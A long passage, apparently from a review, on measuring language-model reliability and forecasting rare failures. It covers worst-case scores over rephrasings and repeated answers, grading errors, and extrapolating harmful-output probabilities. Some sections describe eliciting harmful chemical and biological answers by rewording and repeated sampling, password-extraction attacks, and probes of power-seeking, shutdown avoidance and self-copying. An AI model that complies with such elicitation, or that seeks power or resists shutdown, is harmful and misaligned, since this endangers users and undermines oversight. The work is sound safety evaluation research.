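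The team also could not find a shortcut for identifying the worst wording. Three Llama models and ChatGPT were right 50% to 53% of the time when choosing which of two wordings would give them the better result. Even when the choice was between the best and worst wordings, the most accurate model was right only 59% of the time.

### Ten related instructions

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced reliable@k with a test whose answers a program can check. They took 541 prompts with requirements such as a minimum number of words, and added nine related prompts to each. Three rephrase the original, three add a harmless extra requirement, and three change the task or a requirement, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". A model passes a group only if it meets the checked requirements of all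 ten prompts. The team tested 46 models, by default set to always pick the most likely next word.

GPT-5 did best, passing 95.9% of the original prompts and 78.4% of the groups of ten. Only part of the drop comes from rephrasing, as the results for smaller groups show:

| Prompts that GPT-5 had to pass | Success |
|---|---|
| Original only | 95.9% |
| Original and three rephrasings | 90.4% |
| Original and three with a changed task or requirement | 88.7% |
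| Original and three with an extra requirement | 86.5% |
| All ten | 78.4% |

The 17.5-point drop can't all be attributed to sensitivity to wording, because six of the nine added prompts ask for something slightly different. Some drop is also inevitable. If GPT-5 had failed each prompt independently 4.1% of the time, it would have passed only 66% of the groups. Its actual score is higher, so its failures must be concentrated in fewer groups.

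Dong and colleagues stress that reliable@10 can change the ranking of models. Google's Gemma-3-IT-27B ranked 17th among the 26 open models on the original prompts and 7th on the groups. Its exact rank on the groups is uncertain, because the models in second to eighth place were within 2.2 points of one another and each score has a standard error of about 2 points. It is safer to conclude that Gemma nearly closed a gap of about six points with the models in second and third place.

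### Repeated answers to medical questions

Worst-at-k comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. In mid-2025, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* used it in a repeated test of 60 clinical cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.6 to 0.8 for k from 1 to 3, but about 0.4 at k = 10. By k = 10, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B had fallen by two thirds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was below 0.1.

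MedGPT, a specialised medical model, had the highest score at every k, and its score fell by about a third. Several of the researchers work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT, so an independent replication would be valuable.

OpenAI still uses HealthBench. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, the version available to free users, performed about as well as the company's strongest models on a combination of health tests. It also reports that the share of health answers with at least one flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. Both results are averages over many questions, so neither measures how often the same question gets a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

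A model with a slightly higher average score can have a much lower worst score. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) compared five models' answers to 948 real patient questions with physicians' answers, and scored each as wrong (0), partly correct (50) or correct (100). Claude Haiku averaged 54.4 and GPT-4o 53.4, but Claude Haiku was wrong 19.2% of the time and GPT-4o 11.7%. The study didn't measure repeated answers, but if each model made its errors independently and at the same rate on every question, worst-at-5 would be about 17 for Claude Haiku and 27 for GPT-4o.

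### Business tasks and long conversations

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent large set of repeated tests, which covers AI agents that handle customer requests. Its 507 tasks include changing a hotel booking and updating an insurance claim. The agent talks to a simulated user and works with a simulated company database. A program then checks that the right records have changed and no others. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

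| Model | Average success | Success on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 points in average score but by 30 points in the share of tasks completed on all 20 attempts. Claude Opus 5 completes nearly half the tasks almost every time, while Kimi-K3 succeeds less consistently. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so for most of them its problem is consistency.

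The values in the last column are probably too high, because the team raised each task's observed success rate to the 20th power. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts adds 0.36 to the total, while the unbiased estimate would add nothing. But with 20 attempts, the unbiased estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1, which makes it noisier.

Milletarì and Kundu, who also worked on that benchmark, compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after further training on similar tasks. Average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, and the estimates of all-k success rose too. The probability of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training seems to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already do, without enabling it to do many new ones.

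Repeated attempts can vary even more when users reveal what they want in stages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split 600 instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. They ran ten conversations per instruction with each of 15 models. Scores were 39% lower on average than when the model received the whole instruction at once.

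The team also split the decline into a loss of *aptitude* and a rise in *unreliability*. Aptitude is the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models lose reliability much more than ability.

On right-or-wrong tasks, which make up four of the six types in the study, much of this result follows from how aptitude and unreliability are defined. With the usual percentile calculation, two successes in ten are enough for an aptitude of 100, and two failures are enough for a 10th percentile of 0. If a model's success rate on every instruction falls from 90% to 65%, its aptitude stays at about 100, but its expected unreliability rises from 30 to 92. The fall in the average score is therefore better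 evidence of a problem than the split between aptitude and unreliability.

The conversations also mix the two sources of variation, because the simulated user's messages differ from run to run. Lowering the simulated user's temperature from 1 to 0 reduced GPT-4o-mini's unreliability from 49.8 to 38.5. With the model's own temperature also at 0, unreliability was still around 30 for the two models tested. But when GPT-4o received complete instructions in a single message, setting its temperature to 0 reduced its unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8. The models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

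### Whether the request has stayed the same

A low worst-prompt score may mean that a rephrasing changed the request. Evaluators can ask people who don't know the results whether the same answer would satisfy both versions. They can also use the new wording to grade answers that passed under the original. If those answers now fail, either the request has changed or the grader is inconsistent.

Comparing models also helps identify faulty rephrasings, because one that lost essential information should hurt every model. Cao and colleagues found almost no wordings that were the worst for every model they tested. Even among the three Llama models, only 2% of the worst wordings were the same. Faulty rephrasings are therefore unlikely to explain most of the fall to 9.38, although a few may have contributed.

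As a control, Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the pieces of an instruction as a list in one message, and scores averaged 95% of those for the original text. Splitting and rewording the instructions therefore explains only a small part of the 39% drop.

Dong and colleagues used another language model to reject faulty prompts. When they planted errors in 3,000 prompts, the model caught all but three. Planted errors may be easier to spot than accidental ones, but GPT-5's score separately limits how many groups can contain a prompt that is impossible to satisfy. GPT-5 passed all ten prompts in 78.4% of the groups, so at most 21.6% can contain an impossible one.

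### Grading errors

Taking the worst score greatly magnifies the effect of a grader that sometimes rejects right answers. If every answer is right but the grader fails 2% of them at random, the average score is 98%, but all-10 success is only 82% and all-20 success is 67%. If the grader fails a share $e$ of right answers at random and never passes a wrong one, measured all-k success is the true rate multiplied by $(1-e)^k$.

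Graded scores have the same problem. If ten answers are equally good and the grader adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5 points, the lowest of the ten scores will average 7.7 points below the true value. An evaluator can measure this effect by grading the same answer ten times, since any difference between the scores must come from the grader. Averaging repeated grades reduces random noise but doesn't correct errors the grader makes every time.

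In the clinical study, DeepSeek-R1 graded all the answers, including its own. The researchers compared its verdicts on 411 cancer-care criteria with those of physicians, using *macro-F1*, which averages accuracy measures for the "met" and "not met" verdicts. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.601, and the physicians averaged 0.625 when compared with one another. Coin tosses would score about 0.5 if half the criteria were met. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with the physicians nearly as often as they agreed with one another, but that agreement was only modest. At k = 10, each case's score is the lowest of ten grades, so part of the steep decline may come from the grading.

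When the reported score is a minimum, the answers with the lowest grades are the most important to recheck. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) describes such a check on real conversations from four countries. An automatic judge had labelled 128 of the sampled conversations high-risk, and one of the researchers found a concrete failure in every one. This suggests that the judge raised few false alarms, but doesn't show how many dangerous answers it missed. A stronger check would use several readers, include conversations that the judge rated safe, and hide the judge's labels from the readers.

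Programs that check results avoid some of these errors, but a simulated user can still cause a failure. Li, Ko and colleagues had two language models look for messages in which the simulated user said something its instructions did not support. Two people who reviewed 120 messages mostly agreed when the models judged a message supported, but agreed much less often when the models judged one unsupported. The real error rate may therefore be lower than the models' estimate. Even so, if simulator mistakes spoiled only 1% of otherwise successful attempts, the rate of success on all 20 attempts would fall by 18%.

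### Wordings that people rarely use

The worst score across rephrasings may come from a wording that hardly anyone would use. Suppose a model always succeeds on ten wordings and always fails on an eleventh, which one user in a thousand chooses. Its worst-prompt score is 0, although 99.9% of users get a good answer. But the users who get a bad answer may have something in common, such as a first language.

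Evaluators can collect wordings from users' messages, with permission, or describe a situation to a sample of users and ask each to write their own request. If they choose the users at random, reliable@k is the probability that k different users would all get a good answer. Evaluators can also report the average score on the worst 10% of wordings, weighted by how often people use them. Unlike the minimum, this average stabilizes as the sample of wordings grows.

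The number of repeated answers should also match how people use the system. A company whose agent handles the same type of refund every day may want to know how often 20 attempts in a row all succeed. Someone who asks a question once needs to know the probability that a single answer is right, which Milletarì and Kundu consider a central measure of practical performance.

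## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

A model that handles 99.999% of requests safely will still fail many times if enough people use it. At that rate, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no failures, while a million queries in use would produce about ten. By the calculation described earlier, passing all 1,000 tests gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate, which would still allow about 3,000 failures in a million queries.

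A larger test may still miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a chatbot that wrongly complies with one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in use would contain about a hundred.

Jones and colleagues try to get more information from each test query by measuring how likely it was to cause a failure, even if it didn't cause one. They then extrapolate from the queries with the highest probabilities.

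### Elicitation probability and three kinds of risk

As defined earlier, the elicitation probability of a query x is the chance that a sampled answer o shows a behaviour B:

$$p(x) = \Pr_{o\,\sim\,\text{model}(x)}[B(o)=1].$$

A model that refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 will almost certainly refuse it in a test with one answer per query. The request's elicitation probability, the chance that the model complies, is still 0.1%, which matters if many people send it.

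Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to define three risks for a deployment with n queries. The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among them. The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ. The *aggregate risk* is the probability that at least one harmful answer appears when the model answers each query once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

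Two models can have the same aggregate risk for different reasons. Suppose each receives a million queries. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer on each query. The second has a 63% chance on a single query and no chance on the rest.

| | Risk spread over all queries | Risk in one query |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 0.0001% | 63% |
| Behaviour frequency, with τ = 50% | 0 | 1 in a million |
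| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |

Blocking one query would remove the risk from the second model, but blocking individual queries would hardly reduce the risk from the first. An attacker who finds the dangerous query for the second model can also repeat it until it works.

### A line through the ten highest scores

The forecast starts by converting each elicitation probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p),$$

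using natural logarithms. The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit. It is 0 when p is about 37% and 4.6 when p is 99%.

Let S(ψ) be the share of queries with a score above ψ. The method assumes that for the highest scores

$$\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where a is negative. To estimate a and b, the evaluator sorts the scores of the m test queries and gives the i-th highest a tail share of i/(m + 1). The evaluator then fits a straight line to the ten highest by least squares. In a test of 1,000 queries, these ten run from about the top 1% to the top 0.1%.

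Write Q(n) for the score that one query in n exceeds. Its tail share is 1/n, so

$$-\log n = a\,Q(n) + b, \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}.$$

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues contains log n − b, which does not follow from the line before it. The correct expression is log n + b, as Schwarzer and Niekum print it.

For example, suppose one test query in 100 has a score above −1.5 and one in 1,000 has a score above −1.0. To keep the arithmetic simple, take the line through these two points instead of fitting ten. Its slope is

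$$a = \frac{-6.91+4.61}{-1.0+1.5} = -4.61,$$

and b is −11.51. For n = 100,000, log n is 11.51, so the forecast score is 0 and the forecast probability is 37%. With the misprinted sign, the score would be 5 and the probability 99%.

| One query in | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 10,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 100,000 | 0 | 37% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 55% |

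The first two rows come from the test and the others are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in n adds 0.5 to the score, which multiplies −log p by 0.61.

The same line gives the other two risks. A threshold of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, which the line reaches at about one query in 540,000, so that is the forecast behaviour frequency. The aggregate risk comes from a simulated deployment, which draws most elicitation probabilities from those measured in the test and the rarest ones from the line.

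Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, partly justifies the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values approximately follows one of three families of distribution. In one of these, the Gumbel family, log S is nearly straight in the tail. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel family here by analogy with model training, where loss falls predictably as computation increases. They reason that searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation.

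This doesn't guarantee a straight line over the range of the forecast. For instance, the highest of many normally distributed values also tends towards a Gumbel distribution. If the scores were normally distributed, one in 100 would lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and one in 1,000 more than 3.09. A line through these points puts the one-in-100,000 score at 4.62, but the true value is 4.26.

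### Forecasts for harmful requests

Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured the probability that the tested model would reply to a query with one specific harmful sentence. This measurement takes a single pass through the model instead of thousands of sampled answers. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions.

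A *log-normal* baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores ψ in the test. The table gives the average error of each method in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The behaviour-frequency forecasts used the probability of a key word in the harmful sentence, because the probabilities of whole sentences were usually too small to cross a threshold.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest | Log-normal baseline |
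|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of 50, and one of 2.4 to a factor of 250. The baseline does worse because it relies mostly on ordinary queries, which contain little information about the riskiest ones. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error for worst-query risk from 2.0 to 1.3, but reduced the baseline's by less than 0.1.

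The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore has a substantial chance of being badly wrong.

Forecasts that are too low are the greater safety concern. The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. The line tends to overestimate partly because of how the ten points are placed. The highest of 1,000 scores is given a tail share of about 1 in 1,000, but the true share varies between tests, and its logarithm is on average 0.58 lower. Schwarzer and Niekum calculate the effect for perfectly straight tails. With 1,000 test queries and the tail in the example above, forecasts of the one-in-100,000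 score would average 0.46 instead of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 53% instead of 37%.

Placing the points differently can remove this average bias but not the chance variation. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for a deployment about 20 times as large as the test, the best forecast of this general type from ten scores still has a typical error of about 2.3 in log n, which is like misjudging the number of queries by a factor of ten.

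The probability of one fixed sentence also leaves out all other wordings of the same information. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the key word appeared anywhere. Their forecasts of worst-query risk had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for reporting the highest probability in the test. When a deployment query reached 50% but no test query had, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four. An evaluator would also need to know how often a forecast above 50% is a false alarm.

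For another experiment, on ordinary use, the team generated about 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.06 orders of magnitude for the line and 0.12 for the baseline. These errors look much smaller partly because many of the probabilities were already high. For questions on which no test prompt had reached 50%, the error was 0.19 for the line and 0.28 for the baseline.

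In all these experiments, the deployment was at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion in deployment would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million, and nobody has checked the forecasts at that scale.

### Estimating each probability with fewer answers

Sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries takes a million answers, and still cannot reliably detect an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduced this cost in April 2026 with importance sampling, the reweighting method described earlier for shifted patient data. They sample from a deliberately less safe version of the model, then correct for how much more often it gives each answer. If P(o) is the original model's probability of answer o and R(o) the altered model's, the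 estimate from k answers is

$$\hat p = \frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(o_i)}{R(o_i)}\,B(o_i).$$

Suppose only one answer is harmful. The original model gives it with probability 0.0001 and the altered model with probability 0.2. In 500 answers from the altered model, about 100 are harmful, and each is given a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The estimate is 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability, with a standard error of about 9% of that value. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would find no harmful answer 95% of the time.

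Real savings are smaller because there are many harmful answers with different weights. Very large weights would again make the estimate unstable, so Angell and colleagues keep the two models close together. They alter the internal signals associated with refusal, mix the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, and can switch back to the original after the first few words. They then search these settings for the combination they expect to give the most stable estimates. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial models.

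The estimates needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The comparison could hardly have shown a larger reduction, since 500 answers is already a twentieth of 10,000. The comparison is also weakest for the rarest failures, because it left out queries whose reference sample contained no harmful answer. If the true probability of a harmful answer is 1 in 10,000, a reference sample of 10,000 answers contains none 37% of the time.

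The models looked less safe when they were sampled repeatedly. The team sent 313 harmful requests, without any special tricks, to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

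Some of this increase could come from the automatic judge. If a judge mislabeled one safe answer in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. People would need to check the flagged answers to find out how often this happened.

Small changes in wording also had large effects. Another model wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request to spread prejudice raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high, but new samples confirmed a real difference. In a subset of 100 requests, 11% of the original wordings produced a harmful answer within 100 attempts, compared with 61% of the worst rewordings.

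Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the worst-query risk on unseen queries. If F(τ) is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is

$$1-F(\tau)^n .$$

For example, if 0.1% of test queries exceed the threshold τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will exceed it is 63%. Predictions from a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings agreed well with results on the other 70%.

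This task is easier than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. It involves no extrapolation, so if no test query exceeds τ, the predicted chance is zero for any number of new queries. The new queries also closely resemble the test queries, because the 25 rewordings of each request are split at random and virtually every request in the second set has other versions in the first. Holding out whole requests, or whole subjects, would be a stronger test.

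Angell and colleagues suggest that an evaluator could combine the two methods by estimating the probabilities with importance sampling and extrapolating from them with a fitted line. The evaluator would have to estimate the ten highest probabilities again with fresh samples to avoid the winner's curse.

### Rare outputs in small models

Earlier work estimated how rarely random inputs lead a model to give a particular answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for doing this on three small language models that always pick their most likely next token (a word or part of a word). Wu and Hilton first ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probability of each token being picked, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model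 runs, too few to expect even one example by random sampling.

Importance sampling also works here, applied to inputs instead of answers. A search favours inputs that make the target word more likely, and the estimate corrects for this bias. The alternative, *activation extrapolation*, uses the model's internal state just before it outputs a word. One version splits this state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,536 observed states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these artificial states that would produce the target word.

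Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches beat the best constant guess. But importance sampling has to find some inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton describe a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A method based on the model's internal workings might therefore detect a risk of failure even when no search can find an input that causes it.

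*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) continued this work with a method that moves towards the rare event in stages. It starts with a collection of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them, and repeats with a stricter requirement. If a tenth of the states pass each of eight stages, the estimated probability is $0.1^8$, or 1 in 100 million. The copies come from a fitted model of typical internal states, so errors in that model cause errors in the estimate.

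Parulekar and Liu also show that the choice of best method depends on how an evaluator scores the errors. Wu and Hilton had used a loss that depends on the true probability p and the estimate q:

$$\frac pq - \ln\frac pq - 1 .$$

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, while one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu replaced the loss with one that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

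When overestimates and underestimates are about equally bad, the staged method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates are much worse, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate. An evaluator should decide how bad each kind of error is before comparing methods, or the comparison may favour whichever method is more pessimistic.

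Single words from small models differ greatly from a harmful plan that an agent carries out over many steps. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) extends rare-event methods to properties of whole texts, but its experiments measure the readability of stories from a small model. There is still little evidence about how well such estimates work for large commercial models.

### A new kind of query

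Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they ensured this in their experiments by splitting one collection of generated queries into test and deployment sets. Their results show how risk grows with the number of queries, but they did not study what happens when the distribution of queries changes.

Even without a shift, a test can miss a rare kind of query, like the trigger inputs described earlier. If that kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the probability that it is absent from m test queries but present among n deployment queries is

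$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big].$$

For ε = 1 in 10,000, m = 1,000 and n = 100,000, this is 90%. Suppose the model in the earlier example has an elicitation probability of 99% on such queries. The forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 37%, because all ten points on the line come from other kinds of query. The line would reach 99% only at about 160 trillion queries, but a deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten of the dangerous ones.

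If the new kind of query appears only after the test, perhaps because someone publishes a new way to trick the model, its share of the test distribution is zero, so a larger test drawn from the same distribution will never include it. Fitting a different curve to the same ten scores won't help either because, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the scores contain no information about the missing kind.

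Schwarzer and Niekum tested the effect of a shift between test and deployment with a game in which a model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest family of attempts to extract the password and the deployment contained the others, the squared error of the forecast log-probability rose from 3.08 to 13.83. In natural logarithms, the typical error grew from a factor of about 6 to about 40. The unshifted version was already hard by design, because it contained rare, specially optimised attacks that a small test would usually miss.

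The team also tried real prompts, taking those marked as toxic from a public collection of chatbot conversations and measuring the probability that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so real tails can bend upwards even without a shift between test and deployment.

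However, real tails do not always bend that way. On a broader set of prompts that included the toxic ones, forecasts of the same kind of score were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts, nearly right with 5,000 and too high with 25,000. Each deployment was ten times as large as its test. Forecasts for three other measures, including answer length, were too high on average at all three test sizes. A fixed safety margin would therefore be too small in some cases and unnecessary in others.

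Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two distributions can be almost identical by common measures of distance and still have very different tails, so checking that test and deployment queries look similar overall is not enough. In one construction, deployment matches the test except that two queries in a million come from a new, high-scoring kind. The KL divergence between them can be as small as 0.00003, yet the score that one query in a million exceeds is 10 units higher in deployment. On the ψ scale, a 10-unit increase is enough to raise an elicitation probability from 6.6% to over 99.9%.

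An evaluator can allow for a shift by assuming a limit on how much more common high-risk queries become in deployment. If, for every high score, the share of deployment queries above it is at most ρ times the share in the test, the worst-query forecast for n deployment queries should use ρn in place of n. With ρ = 10, the forecast for 100,000 queries in the earlier example rises from 37% to 55%. But the limit has to come from outside the test and, as with the earlier limits on density ratios, no finite ρ covers scores that the test distribution can't produce.

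Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead by training it until its riskiest scores follow the fitted line. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error under the shift by a factor of about 59. The training used samples from the shifted distribution, so the result doesn't show that the method protects against a shift nobody anticipated.

Wu and Hilton suggest making the test distribution wide enough that any input the model might receive has at least a small probability. The evaluator would then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output, however tiny, instead of waiting for one to appear in a sample. This approach would require accurate estimates for large models and long answers, which existing methods don't provide.

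Jones and colleagues propose monitoring a deployed model's highest elicitation probabilities and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This can reveal a gradual change before a harmful answer appears, but it would give little warning of a new kind of query that produces one on the first attempt.
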